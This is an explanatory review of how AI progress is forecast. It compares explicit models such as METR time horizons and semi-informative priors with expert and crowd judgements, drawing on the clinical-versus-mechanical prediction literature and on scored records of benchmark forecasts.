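# Model-based and judgement-based forecasting of AI progress

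## Two ways of making a forecast

AI forecasting means estimating what artificial intelligence systems will be able to do, and when. Some questions are narrow and near-term, such as what the best score on a particular test will be by the end of the year. Others concern milestones that may be decades away. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) usually means a system that can do most economically valuable work at least as well as people can, though writers define it in many ways. Transformative AI (TAI) is AI that changes the economy or society about as much as the Industrial Revolution did. A timeline is an estimate of when such a milestone will arrive.

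A model-based forecast is calculated from stated inputs by a stated rule, so anyone can rerun it. A judgement-based forecast is a date or probability that a person or group gives without an explicit rule for producing it. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks trends in AI, used this division in a 2023 review of ten published timelines. It separated the outputs of explicit models from the views of notable individuals and the pooled answers of groups, such as survey respondents and users of forecasting websites. Epoch AI expected models to supply a starting estimate from a limited set of considerations, and people's judgements to take in everything they know, including the models. Agreement between the two kinds of forecast is therefore weaker confirmation than it looks, since the person may have read the model before making a judgement.

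The division is much older than AI forecasting. Grove and Meehl's *Comparative efficiency of informal (subjective, impressionistic) and formal (mechanical, algorithmic) prediction procedures* described two ways of making a prediction from the same data about a person, such as interview ratings and test results. In the clinical method, someone considers the data informally, perhaps after discussing the case with colleagues. In the mechanical method, an equation or other fixed procedure combines the data.

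Forecasting researchers distinguish statistical from judgemental forecasting, and some of them draw the line in a slightly different place. *AIA Forecaster* (Alur, Stadie and colleagues, 2025) defines statistical forecasting as building a mathematical model from tables of data or from simulation, and judgemental forecasting as reasoning from past experience and unstructured material such as news articles. In the paper's example, a company that wants to know whether a property will gain value next year can build a model from similar properties and recent market trends. Then a news story reports that the foundation of a nearby building is shifting. This is clearly bad for the price, but it is hard to turn the story into a variable. The paper's own forecasting system consists of language models that search the news and state a probability, and the paper classes it as judgemental even though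 it is software.

That example also shows why forecasters still use judgement when they have models. *Aggregating predictions from experts* (2019), a review of ways to combine expert opinion, explains that statistical models lose accuracy when data are sparse, missing or changing fast. In *Key principles*, a section of a forecasting textbook, Hyndman describes evaluating a process for forecasting monthly volumes and spending from government data. He found that judgement about new policies and newly listed items gave better forecasts than a statistical model alone, and that a more structured process could have made the forecasts more accurate and consistent.

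### Three properties that need not go together

The word "model" calls to mind a curve drawn through many data points and extended into the future. That picture combines three properties a forecast can have: it can be explicit, meaning that its author states the rule; it can use a large amount of data; and it can extrapolate a trend, meaning that it fits a curve to past values of some quantity and continues it forward.

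The time horizon, a measure that the research organisation METR introduced in 2025, supports forecasts with all three. It is the length of task, measured by the time a skilled human needs, that an AI system completes at a stated success rate, usually 50%. According to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND report that language models largely drafted and the researchers then checked, the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025, and more recent data suggested a faster pace. The data are the results of successive systems on timed tasks, and the rule is that the horizon keeps doubling at the same pace. If the seven-month pace holds, systems can carry out week-long subprojects by the late 2020s. At the faster pace, they can do so by late 2026 or early 2027. The rule is explicit in both forecasts, but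 somebody still has to choose which period of data to extrapolate.

Tom Davidson's "semi-informative priors" model, one of the ten timelines in Epoch AI's review, is just as explicit and uses almost no data. It treats AI research as a series of trials, all of them failures so far, and estimates the chance that the next one will succeed. It starts from Laplace's rule of succession, which puts that chance at 1/(*n* + 2) after *n* failures. For the first trial this gives one half, which is far too high for the first year of AI research. A generalisation of the rule replaces the 2 with 1/*p*, where *p* is the chance of success assigned to the first trial. The chance of at least one success in the next *m* trials is then *m*/(*n* + *m* + 1/*p* − 1).

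Suppose each calendar year is one trial and the field began in 1956, so that 64 trials had failed by 2020. If *p* is one half, the chance of success by 2036, sixteen trials later, is 16/81, or about 20%. It falls to 9% if *p* is 1 in 100 and 4% if *p* is 1 in 300. A critic can check every step, but the calculation uses only two observations, the start date and the lack of success so far, and the choice of *p* alone changes the answer almost fivefold. Davidson also examined other definitions of a trial, such as a year of one researcher's work, which account for the field's growth.

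A forecaster can also extrapolate a trend from data without stating a rule, for example by looking at METR's chart and saying that AI will probably manage month-long projects by 2029.

### Epoch AI's comparison

A good timeline of either kind is a probability distribution over arrival dates rather than a single year. The median is the year by which the forecaster puts the chance of arrival at 50%, and it is not necessarily the most likely year. An 80% interval runs from the year by which the chance is 10% to the year by which it is 90%. Samotsvety, a team of forecasters with a strong record, gave a median of 2043 and an 80% interval from 2024 to 2104.

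Epoch AI divided the five models in its review into inside-view and outside-view models, terms that come from the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky. *Inside outside view*, an entry on the forum LessWrong, gives the example of a person with a project due in thirty days. Using the inside view, which works from the details of the case, she estimates that she can do 20% of the work each day and will finish in five days. She then recalls that she finished all her earlier projects just before the deadline, and so expects to need the full thirty days. This second estimate uses the outside view, which sets the details aside and relies on a class of similar past cases.

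Two of the models are based on the inside view. Ajeya Cotra's biological anchors report uses comparisons with brains and evolution to estimate how much computation it would take to train a transformative system, and then estimates when somebody will be able to afford it. The whole brain emulation model estimates when hardware, funding, brain scanning and neuroscience will each be sufficient to simulate a human brain, and takes the latest of the four dates.

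The outside-view models use less detailed facts. Besides the semi-informative priors, Epoch AI included an insights-based model, which relies on the assumption that researchers make major discoveries at a steady rate and on a guess about what fraction of the necessary ones they have already made. A "phase transitions" model starts from the number of times the economy doubled between past shifts to a new mode of production.

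The judgement-based forecasts came from a 2022 survey of 738 machine-learning researchers (17% of those contacted) by the research group AI Impacts; 314 users of the forecasting website Metaculus; eight members of Samotsvety; and the stated views of Cotra and Holden Karnofsky. Eight Epoch AI staff members weighted each forecast by how trustworthy they thought it was.

| Forecast | Kind | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 | Median | Weight |
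|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological anchors | Model, inside view | 8% | 47% | 78% | 2052 | 0.50 |
| Whole brain emulation | Model, inside view | 1% | 25% | 88% | 2064 | 0.03 |
| Semi-informative priors | Model, outside view | 6% | 11% | 20% | after 2100 | 0.28 |
| Phase transitions | Model, outside view | 3% | 8% | 21% | after 2100 | 0.16 |
| Insights-based | Model, outside view | 4% | 8% | 15% | after 3000 | 0.03 |
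| **Weighted average of models** | | 8% | 27% | 54% | **2089** | |
| Samotsvety | Judgement, group | 28% | 60% | 89% | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Metaculus | Judgement, group | 29% | 63% | 83% | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Cotra | Judgement, individual | 15% | 60% | 97% | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Karnofsky | Judgement, individual | 24% | 44% | 67% | 2060 | 0.12 |
| AI Impacts survey | Judgement, group | 12% | 40% | 74% | 2059 | 0.08 |
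| **Weighted average of judgements** | | 25% | 57% | 88% | **2045** | |

The model-based median was 44 years later than the judgement-based one, which should surprise anyone who thinks formal models exist to make AI look imminent.

The size of that gap is unreliable, though. The ten forecasts do not all define the milestone the same way. Epoch AI averaged the models with one formula and the judgements with another, and it warned that the choice of formula affects the result even more than the weights do. The weights were themselves opinions. One staff member gave biological anchors a weight of 0.14 and another gave it 0.83. The models' average is late mostly because the outside-view models put much of their probability centuries away. By contrast, the biological anchors median of 2052 was earlier than both Karnofsky's median and the surveyed researchers' median.

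Neither kind of forecast inherently gives earlier dates than the other, and their order has changed over time. Sarma and colleagues found in early 2026 that models built on trends in computing power had central estimates in the 2030s, as did prediction markets. The latest large survey of AI researchers that they reviewed, from 2023, had a median of 2047.

Whether a forecast takes an inside or outside view explains more of the 2023 table than whether it comes from a model or from judgement. Epoch AI thought it likely that most of the judgement-based forecasters were reasoning from recent progress and research inputs, which is an inside view, and that this accounted for much of the gap.

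People dispute whether that counts against them. In *Timid Choices and Bold Forecasts*, Kahneman and Lovallo (1993) attributed over-optimistic forecasts to the inside view, because it bases predictions on plans and scenarios and neglects the statistics of the past. A sceptic can take the early dates in the table as another example. But the parallel is imperfect, because the price of computing power can be measured, whereas a planner's hopes for her own project are poor evidence. The outside view also needs a class of similar cases, and it is far from obvious what AGI is similar to. Shifts in the mode of production and failed attempts at AI are both defensible choices, and they lead to different models.

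### Scoring a forecast

Researchers cannot yet score the forecasts for 2050 in that table, but they can score a forecaster's record on questions that have resolved. They look first for calibration, which means that about 70% of the events given a 70% probability should happen. They also look for the ability to tell apart the events that will happen from those that will not, which a well-calibrated forecaster can lack. For example, a weather forecaster who announces the long-run frequency of rain every morning is well calibrated but gives no help in telling wet days from dry ones.

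The Brier score measures the accuracy of probability forecasts. For a single forecast, it is the squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. A forecaster's score is the average over all her forecasts, and lower is better. Suppose Anna gives 80% to an event that happens and 30% to one that does not. Her scores are (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 and (0.3 − 0)² = 0.09, for an average of 0.065. Ben says 50% both times and gets 0.25. Carl says 99% both times. He scores almost zero on the first question and 0.98 on the second, for an average of 0.49, about twice Ben's score.

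Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* (2026) reports that its superforecasters, generalists selected for high accuracy in past tournaments, scored roughly 0.039 on questions drawn from prediction markets, while the best AI system scored 0.059 (lower is better). The company sells its superforecasters' work, so it has a stake in the comparison. A forecaster who gave 80% to every event that happened and 20% to every event that did not would score about 0.039.

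A forecaster gets the best Brier score, on average, by stating the probability she believes. Alur and colleagues found that language models instead hedge towards 50%. A model might give a forecast of 0.6 for an event with a true probability of 0.85, which raises its expected score from 0.13 to 0.19, where lower is better. People tend to err in the opposite direction when they give ranges. Fildes, Goodwin and colleagues report in *Introduction to the Special Issue on Judgment in Forecasting* that these ranges are too narrow, so the truth falls outside them more often than people expect.

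### Measuring fast growth

Most forecasts of AI progress start from benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which lets researchers compare systems built years apart. On MMLU, a test of knowledge across many subjects, the language model GPT-3 scored about 44% in 2020. Sarma and colleagues report that several models had passed 86% by 2024, close to the roughly 90% that human experts reach. Such a benchmark is saturated, meaning that later systems may be much better but can barely score higher. A straight line through MMLU scores would soon pass 100%, which is one reason to forecast quantities without a ceiling, such as the time horizon or the amount of computation that developers use to train a system.

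Those quantities grow by multiplication, so on an ordinary chart the early values all sit close to zero. On a logarithmic scale, equal distances represent equal factors, so the step from 1 to 10 is as long as the step from 10 to 100, and anything with a constant doubling time appears as a straight line. A factor of ten is one order of magnitude and a doubling is about 0.3, so a quantity that doubles every seven months grows tenfold in about 23 months. When factors are multiplied, their orders of magnitude add. If a developer spends ten times as much on computing and each dollar buys a hundred times as much computing, the total rises by 1 + 2 = 3 orders of magnitude, or a thousandfold.

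People forecast exponential growth poorly by intuition alone. Fildes and colleagues note that people tend to damp long-term trends, predicting that a rising series will rise less steeply than it has so far. This helps when a trend is about to slow, but produces large errors when an exponential trend continues.

### The case for quantitative trends

The argument for basing predictions about AI on explicit, quantitative trends consists of four claims, any of which could be false even if the others are true.

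1. Simple rules are more accurate than unaided judgement: Grove, Zald and colleagues, in *Clinical versus mechanical prediction*, pooled studies of human health and behaviour and found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average.
2. AI progress has followed measurable trends, among them a four- to sixfold yearly growth since 2010 in the computation behind leading systems, by Sarma and colleagues' account.
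3. Explicit models can be inspected and corrected, because a critic can change one input and see how far the answer moves.
4. Parts are easier to estimate than wholes, which is why *Forecasting with judgment*, a review of the field, includes decomposition among its strategies for improving human forecasts.

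## Formulas against experts in other fields

Researchers have tested the first of these claims the longest, since the 1920s, on questions whose answers later became known. In 1928 the sociologist Ernest Burgess reported on 3,000 offenders whom Illinois had considered for parole. For each one, he counted how many of 21 facts, such as age, type of offence and work history, were favourable. *The Actuary's Final Word on Algorithmic Decision Making* (Recht, 2025) reports that only one of the 68 men with at least 16 favourable facts committed another crime, compared with 19 of the 25 men with fewer than five.

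Prison psychiatrists had also judged the men's prospects. According to Grove and Meehl, the psychiatrists were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole and much worse at predicting who would fail. They also left a sizeable share of cases undecided, while the count produced a prediction for every man.

The psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 comparisons of this kind in his 1954 book *Clinical versus Statistical Prediction*. The statistical method did at least as well as the clinicians in all of them, once one corrects a statistical error in a study that Meehl had counted as a win for the clinicians. Some of the formulas were very crude. In a 1941 study of electroshock therapy for schizophrenia, Wittman rated patients on 30 variables, many of them impressionistic, and chose the weights by judgement. The resulting scale correctly identified 85% of the 139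 patients who did not improve, while the psychiatric staff identified 49%.

Experts have failed to beat formulas even when they had more information. In a 1943 study, college counsellors predicted first-year grades using test scores, school grades, a personality inventory, an eight-page form and an interview with each student. An equation that used only an aptitude test and the school record was as accurate as the counsellors for women and more accurate for men.

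### The size of the advantage

Grove and colleagues' 2000 meta-analysis covered 617 comparisons from 136 studies and found mechanical methods about 10% more accurate on average. They used the median comparison in each study as that study's result. Grove and Meehl explain that a method counted as the winner only if it led by a margin equivalent to 60% correct predictions against 50%. The mechanical method won in 64 studies (47%), the clinicians won in 8 (6%), and the other 64 were ties.

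If anything, the clinicians had an advantage, because in most studies they had all the data used in the formula and more, and the formula never used data that they lacked. Their training and experience made almost no difference to the result. The eight studies in which clinicians did better had no subject or profession in common, so Grove and Meehl could not identify a type of prediction for which clinicians should be preferred. They suspected that these eight results came from a mixture of chance and the clinicians' extra information.

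Grove and Meehl were inclined to count ties in the formula's favour, because a formula usually costs less to use. That is reasonable for a hospital with thousands of patients. For someone who only wants the most accurate forecast, a formula has seldom been worse than an expert and has been clearly better about half the time.

### Why equal weights work

Most formulas in this literature are linear, meaning they multiply each input by a weight and add the results. Regression chooses the weights that best fit past cases. Dawes (1979) showed in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making* that a formula can do well even if nobody fits the weights.

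One of Dawes's examples concerned 111 psychology students at the University of Oregon, whom the faculty later rated on a five-point scale. He tried to predict these ratings from three facts in each application: Graduate Record Examination (GRE) score, undergraduate grades, and the selectivity of the student's college. He measured accuracy by correlation, which is 0 when predictions have no linear relation to outcomes and 1 when they line up perfectly. The admissions committee's own ratings correlated 0.19 with the faculty's later ratings. A regression reached 0.38 when tested on students whose data had not been used to fit it, and weighting the three facts equally reached 0.48. The committee's figure is uncertain because its rating scale had changed over the years and Dawes could use only 23 of the students to calculate it.

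Equal weighting requires putting the inputs on a common scale first, since a GRE score in the hundreds would otherwise outweigh a grade average below 4. The usual method is to count how many standard deviations each input is above or below the average. Dawes describes one applicant with a GRE score of 750 and a grade average of 3.3, and another with 680 and 3.7. If the averages among applicants are 650 and 3.5, and the standard deviations are 100 and 0.25, the first applicant gets 1.0 − 0.8 = 0.2 and the second gets 0.3 + 0.8 = 1.1, so the second ranks higher. The need for this step may explain why Grove and Meehl found that plain sums of raw scores did less well than fitted formulas.

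Dawes also reported a test that separates consistency from knowledge. Researchers fitted a formula to a judge's predictions, without using the true outcomes, and then used the formula in place of the judge. The formula approximates how much weight the judge gives to each input. The table gives the correlations with the outcomes in four of his five examples (the fifth was a laboratory task about ellipses).

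| Outcome | Judges | Formula copying the judge | Random weights | Equal weights | Fitted weights, new cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neurosis or psychosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.34 | 0.46 |
| Student grades, judges in Illinois | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Student grades, judges in Oregon | 0.37 | 0.43 | 0.51 | 0.60 | 0.57 |
| Later faculty ratings | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.39 | 0.48 | 0.38 |

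The copy did better than the judge every time. Both put about the same weight on each fact, but the copy applied those weights identically to every case, while the judge's weights varied with mood, fatigue and other circumstances. Random weights did about as well as the copied ones, as long as each had the right sign (higher grades count in favour, for instance). So the judges' particular weights added little, but the judges were useful for knowing which facts mattered and in which direction.

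Inconsistency worsens a forecaster's score even when her forecasts are right on average. Suppose 30% of parolees with a certain record reoffend. A forecaster who says 30% for each has an expected Brier score of 0.21, where lower is better. Another says 10% for half of them and 50% for the rest, for reasons unrelated to whether they will reoffend. Her average forecast is also 30%, but her expected score is 0.25. In general, the expected score is *q*(1 − *q*) + (*p* − *q*)², where *q* is the true rate and *p* is the forecast, so every departure from the rate worsens the score unless it reflects real information.

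A different weakness of fitted weights is that they pick up chance patterns in the sample. Dawes estimated that regression needs 15 or 20 past cases per input before it can be expected to beat equal weights on new cases. Regression was clearly best in the study of neurosis and psychosis, which had 861 patients and 11 inputs. Equal weights were slightly better in the studies of student grades, which had 90 students and 10 inputs.

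Formulas have not always beaten experts. When 43 bank loan officers tried to identify the 30 of 60 firms that would go bankrupt, they classified 74% of the firms correctly on average, while formulas built to copy their judgements classified 72% correctly. After a later researcher rescaled the inputs, the formulas did better than the officers. Using only the ratio of assets to liabilities classified 80% of the firms correctly, and only nine officers did better than that.

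Experts are still needed to collect the information that a formula combines. In another study that Dawes describes, doctors examined biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, recorded a set of features and then rated the overall severity. The overall rating had almost no relation to how long the patients lived, but a regression on the features the same doctors had recorded did predict survival. Kuncel (2013) describes the same pattern in later reviews, where people are good at collecting information but worse at combining it.

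### Political experts and "more of the same"

These studies deal with many similar people and a fixed list of facts about each. The psychologist Philip Tetlock tested experts on something closer to ordinary forecasting, the course of political and economic events. His book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005) reports on a project that ran for almost 20 years. According to Collins, in *Expert Political judgment*, Tetlock gave the experts three possible outcomes and asked them to rate the likelihood of each from 0 to 10. For example, the outcomes might be that a government would lose strength, hold its position or gain strength at the next election.

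The experts made about 28,000 predictions. According to Cato Unbound's *About this Issue*, the average expert was only slightly more accurate than random guessing, and slightly less accurate than simple rules that always predicted more of the same. Collins reports in *Tetlock's Expert Political Judgment* that more elaborate statistical models, which forecast a quantity from its own past values and those of related quantities, beat the experts by a wide margin.

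Experts differed more in how they thought than in how much they knew. Tetlock used the term "hedgehogs" for experts who apply one big idea everywhere and "foxes" for those who draw on many smaller, sometimes conflicting ideas. The foxes were better calibrated and better at distinguishing events that would happen from those that would not.

Tetlock rejects the view, often found in popular accounts, that the book shows experts know nothing. In *Fireside chat with Philip Tetlock*, he says that experts know less than they think on some kinds of question and struggle to beat a minimal benchmark on others. *Long range subjective probability*, a later paper he co-wrote, says that reviewers exaggerated how badly the experts did. It gives leader turnover as an example of a question on which they had trouble beating base rates (how often such events had happened before).

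Most of the project's questions were about events one, three or five years ahead. Most governments and borders stay the same over such periods, so a rule that predicts continuity has a large advantage. "More of the same" can mean that a quantity will stay at its present level or that it will keep changing at its present rate. The difference matters for AI because the two forecasts soon diverge widely for anything growing exponentially.

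### The cost of technology

Trends in AI have more in common with the price of solar panels than with parole decisions. In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) tested several formulas for how the cost of a technology falls, using cost and production data for 62 technologies. They fitted each formula to the early part of a record, used it to forecast the later part, and compared the forecasts with the actual costs, a method called hindcasting. They measured error on a logarithmic scale, on which predicting double the true cost is as bad as predicting half of it.

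Two formulas came out ahead, Wright's law and a general form of Moore's law. Wright's law, which the engineer Theodore Wright proposed in 1936, is *C* = *aQ*^(−*b*), where *C* is the cost per unit, *Q* is total production so far, and *a* and *b* are constants for the technology. Each doubling of *Q* multiplies the cost by 2^(−*b*), so if *b* is 0.32, each doubling cuts the cost by about 20%. In the general form of Moore's law, cost falls exponentially with time.

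Moore's law and Wright's law gave almost equally good forecasts because they are equivalent when cumulative production grows exponentially. If *Q* = *e*^(*gt*), Wright's law becomes *C* = *ae*^(−*bgt*), an exponential fall in cost with time, which is Moore's law. Their forecasts differ only if the growth of production changes. A good forecasting record therefore does not establish whether time or cumulative production causes the fall, and the difference becomes important if investment slows.

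Nagy and colleagues concluded that technological progress is forecastable, though errors grew steadily with the forecast horizon. But they compared formulas only with one another, not with experts. Technologies that fail early are also less likely to leave a long record of costs and production, so a database of such records may make progress look smoother than it would to someone betting on a new technology.

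In *Comparing expert elicitation and model-based probabilistic technology cost forecasts*, Meng, Way and colleagues (2021) compared both kinds of forecast with the actual 2019 costs of six energy technologies. The expert forecasts came from elicitation, which means questioning specialists in a structured way to obtain a range of likely values. Meng and colleagues produced the model-based forecasts from various past years, using either Wright's law or Moore's law. They checked whether the 2019 cost fell inside each forecast's stated range and how far it was from the median.

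The models did better on both measures, but both methods underestimated progress in almost all the technologies. Meng and colleagues thought that policies and market forces had probably changed the energy sector in ways that neither kind of forecast captured. Choosing the models over the experts would therefore have reduced the error without removing the bias, and averaging the two would not have removed it either. For 2030, the experts' ranges were generally narrower than the models'. This is consistent with Savage, Davis and colleagues (2021), whose paper *A strategy to improve expert technology forecasts* reported that many experts are seriously overconfident about technology.

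Social pressure may be part of the reason. In Quartz's *Is solar power getting cheaper*, the energy researcher Ajay Gambhir says that experts risk ridicule if they predict an 80% fall in cost over ten years, even though solar costs have already fallen that fast. He also warns that prices could reach a lower limit, and solar prices did rise slightly in early 2021 when polysilicon became expensive.

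The six technologies are a small sample, and they are not independent. CMCC's *Recent technology cost forecasts underestimate the pace of technological change* quotes the researchers' caution that they had studied one period and a set of correlated energy technologies. A policy that made solar panels cheaper than expected may have done the same for batteries, so six misses in the same direction are weaker evidence than six independent misses would be.

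Models also need data, and new technologies have little. *Experience rates of current and future geothermal power technologies* (2026) describes a method for such cases that resembles the Hodgkin's study. Researchers asked experts how complex a technology's components are and how much each installation needs customising, rather than asking them to estimate future costs. A formula then used the history of other technologies to convert the answers into a rate of cost reduction. For solar panels, onshore wind and concentrated solar power, the projected cost ranges overlapped with actual costs by 83% to 100%. This is encouraging, but the researchers already knew these technologies' history, so the test is weaker evidence than a forecast made in advance.

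### Broken legs

Meehl himself gave the best-known example of when a person should overrule a formula. Professor Glotz goes to the cinema on 90% of Fridays, so a formula based on his past habits gives a 90% probability for this Friday. Anyone who knows that he has just broken his leg should put the probability close to zero. The formula has no input for broken legs, and nobody could list every such fact in advance.

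Meehl accepted that clinicians might notice such facts, but replied that someone should record how often they are right when they claim to have found one. Suppose that a formula predicts "yes" for each of 100 people and is correct for 90. A clinician overrules it for 15 of them. If eight of those people are among the formula's ten errors, she ends up with 91 correct. If only five are, she ends up with 85, which is worse than the formula alone. With yes-or-no predictions, overruling the formula improves accuracy only when more than half of the changes are correct. Clinicians may find exceptions too often, since almost every case is unusual in some respect.

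Recht argues that Meehl's setup for the comparison nearly guarantees that formulas will win. The questions have a short list of possible answers, the data are machine-readable, the future resembles the past, and forecasters are scored on their average performance. Under those conditions, the best forecast for each group of similar cases depends only on how often the outcome occurs in that group, which a table of past rates estimates directly. Recht accepts the evidence but questions how far it extends, and Meehl also thought that open-ended questions needed human expertise.

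Of the conditions a formula depends on, resemblance to the past is the one whose failure is easiest to miss. Formulas become less accurate as the population changes, so technology companies constantly retrain their prediction systems. Recht notes that some medical risk scores stay the same for decades, although they stop working well within years.

Several of the conditions hold less well for geopolitical questions, because much of the evidence is news that is hard to quantify and few past cases are clearly similar. Skilled generalists can do well on such questions, especially when they start with a base rate and adjust it for the details. IFP's *Can policymakers trust forecasters* argues that their forecasts are useful to governments even if they are only somewhat more accurate than those of experts.

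### Which conditions hold for AI

Short-range questions about measured quantities come closest to the conditions in which formulas outperform experts. Benchmark scores and the computation used to train leading systems are already numbers, developers release new systems often, and forecasters learn within months whether they were right. A forecast that departs from the trend on such a question needs a reason, and it should be possible to check how often similar reasons have been correct.

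AI trends are only partly stable. Some have lasted for years, but the time horizon's doubling time appears to have shortened, and extrapolating a trend soon goes beyond the range of the observed data. A new patient usually falls within the range of earlier patients, whereas an AI system with a time horizon of a month has no earlier cases to compare it with.

Broken legs are probably common too. A government may restrict chip sales, a developer may find a much better training method, or a company may halt a project, and none of these events appears in past data until after it has happened. People who follow the field closely may hear of them early, but they mostly lack the tally that Meehl asked for, which would show whether their forecasts were more accurate when they departed from the trend.

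There are no earlier arrivals of AGI from which to calculate a rate or fit weights. Dawes recommended equal weights even where nobody can measure the outcome, as long as people know which facts count in its favour. A forecaster could apply his method to AI by standardising computing power, benchmark scores and investment and adding them up. The sum would show that 2026 is further along than 2023, but not what total corresponds to AGI. Dawes's formulas only had to rank applicants, because a ranking is all an admissions committee needs. To get a date for AGI, somebody has to decide where the threshold lies, and the studies of parolees and patients offer no evidence on whether a formula or an expert would place it better.

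## How judgement-based forecasts of AI are made and how they have scored

Besides dates for AGI, people have forecast benchmark scores, company revenues and narrower AI milestones, and many of those forecasts can now be checked against outcomes. Most of the forecasts come from one-off surveys, tournaments and standing panels, which differ in who takes part and how much incentive participants have to think carefully.

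### Surveys, tournaments and panels

A survey asks many people for their forecasts once. AI Impacts, for example, polls researchers who publish at leading machine-learning conferences. Most of them have no record as forecasters and lose nothing by being wrong. Each respondent gives three pairs of a year and a probability for a milestone, such as a 10% chance by 2030, 50% by 2045 and 90% by 2090 (Adamczewski, 2024, *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*).

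The answers depend heavily on wording. In the 2023 survey, researchers gave a 50% chance that unaided machines would outperform humans at every task by 2047, and a 50% chance that all occupations would be fully automatable by 2116. These dates ought to be close, since an occupation consists of tasks, but they are 69 years apart. Sarma and colleagues also warn of selection bias and of anchoring, the tendency to stay near a number one has just seen. AI Impacts checked for selection in 2023 and found that most groups of researchers replied at similar rates.

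In a tournament, the organisers set questions with closing dates, score the answers and usually pay for accuracy. The Forecasting Research Institute (2025), or FRI, a group that studies forecasting methods, recruited 80 experts and 89 superforecasters for its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament in 2022. According to Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament*, participants were to work in teams, try to persuade one another and compete for cash prizes. The plan was for the experts' knowledge and the superforecasters' skill to bring them to a shared answer, but they never reached one on most of the risks.

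Forecasting websites work like permanent tournaments. Some are prediction markets, where people trade contracts that pay out if an event happens, and the price serves as the group's estimate of the event's probability.

A standing panel questions the same people repeatedly, which helps to separate changes of mind from changes in who replied. In the AI Impacts surveys, the forecast date for machines outperforming people at every task moved 13 years earlier between 2022 and 2023, and a panel would have shown more clearly how many individuals had revised their views. FRI's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) began in 2025 with 339 experts, who answer new questions roughly every month, alongside superforecasters and members of the public.

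The panellists disagree considerably. Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, found that about half of the variation in the forecasts came from disagreement between experts and about half from each expert's stated uncertainty about their own answer. A median reported without its spread leaves out both the disagreement and the uncertainty.

### Combining the answers

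The organisers then have to combine hundreds of answers into one. AI Impacts fits a smooth curve to each person's three points, which gives a probability for every year, and then combines the curves. Both steps require choices that affect the result. AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, used a simpler method for its 2025 survey. It took the median of the respondents' median forecasts, according to the AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026*.

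Suppose three people give chances of 5%, 10% and 90% that a milestone will arrive by 2035. The median is 10% and the average is 35%. If the third person says 40% instead, the average falls to about 18% and the median stays at 10%. The median therefore limits the effect of a careless or extreme answer, but it also discards most of what a well-informed minority knows. Neither the median nor the average removes an error that everyone shares.

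### Steinhardt's benchmark forecasts, 2021 to 2023

In August 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of AI performance on four benchmarks from Hypermind, a site that pays forecasters for accuracy. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a set of problems from mathematics contests. Forecasters predicted the best score any system would have reached by 30 June in each of the next four years.

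The best MATH score at the time was 6.9%. The forecasters expected it to reach 12.7% by June 2022, but it reached 50.3%. On MMLU they expected 57.1%, and the best system scored about 68%. They had given very low probabilities to scores this high on either benchmark. Scores on a benchmark for recognising actions in video also rose somewhat faster than they expected, while scores on a test of image recognition under deliberate interference rose more slowly.

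Steinhardt had not expected this either. In 2021 he found the forecasters' prediction that MATH scores would pass 50% by 2025 surprisingly high. He suspected that the site's software partly caused the misses by limiting how wide a distribution could be. But he had also paid about $2,500 for a separate forecast from Samotsvety, whose members could draw any distribution they liked. The score reached in 2022 was at about the 75th percentile of their forecast for 2026.

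The MATH result depended heavily on timing. Google published the 50.3% score, from a language model called Minerva, on the day the question closed. The previous record was about 7%, so if Google had published a day later, the same forecast of 12.7% would have been too high. When benchmark scores rise in jumps, a forecast's accuracy can depend on the closing date. Timing does not explain the error in the MMLU forecast.

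In July 2022, Steinhardt published his own forecasts for the second year. He reasoned partly from overall trends and partly from a list of likely improvements, with a guess at how much each would add. By June 2023 the best MATH score was 69.6%, the 41st percentile of his distribution, meaning he had put a 41% chance on a score that low or lower. The MMLU result was at his 66th percentile. His median forecast was slightly too high for MATH and slightly too low for MMLU, but both results were well inside his range.

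Metaculus users did about as well as Steinhardt, or slightly better. Hypermind's forecasters did well on MATH but missed badly on MMLU again. He had warned in advance that their MMLU median of 72.5% looked too low, because combining two already published methods would give about 74%.

In his post-mortem, he found that he had named most of the improvements that mattered but had forgotten that larger models would also train on more data. Most of the improvements on his list took place, although he had expected only some of them to. Two questions are too few to establish that he is a good forecaster, but they show that a person could make reasonable forecasts of these benchmarks a year ahead, soon after a crowd had failed to.

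### The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute (FRI)'s tournament had 172 questions, of which 38 had resolved by mid-2025. They covered AI, renewable energy, carbon capture, and nuclear and biological weapons. In *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?*, FRI reports the probability each group had given to four AI results.

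| Result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU | 7.2% | 25.0% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of reading long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| **Average** | **9.7%** | **24.6%** |

Multiplying the superforecasters' four probabilities gives a chance of about 1 in 32,000 that all four results would occur. But the results, like the energy costs in the last section, were not independent, because they all depended on the same rapid improvement in language models.

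Superforecasters' first forecasts of the MATH score for 2024 were particularly low. Before they took account of Minerva, they gave only a 5% chance to a score above 55%, which Minerva had nearly reached in the summer of 2022.

Forecasters instead overestimated progress in climate technology. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 per kilogram in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the experts' was $3.50. Machines that remove carbon dioxide directly from the air captured 10,000 tonnes that year. The superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000 tonnes, 32 times the actual amount, and the experts' was 600,000 tonnes, 60 times the actual amount.

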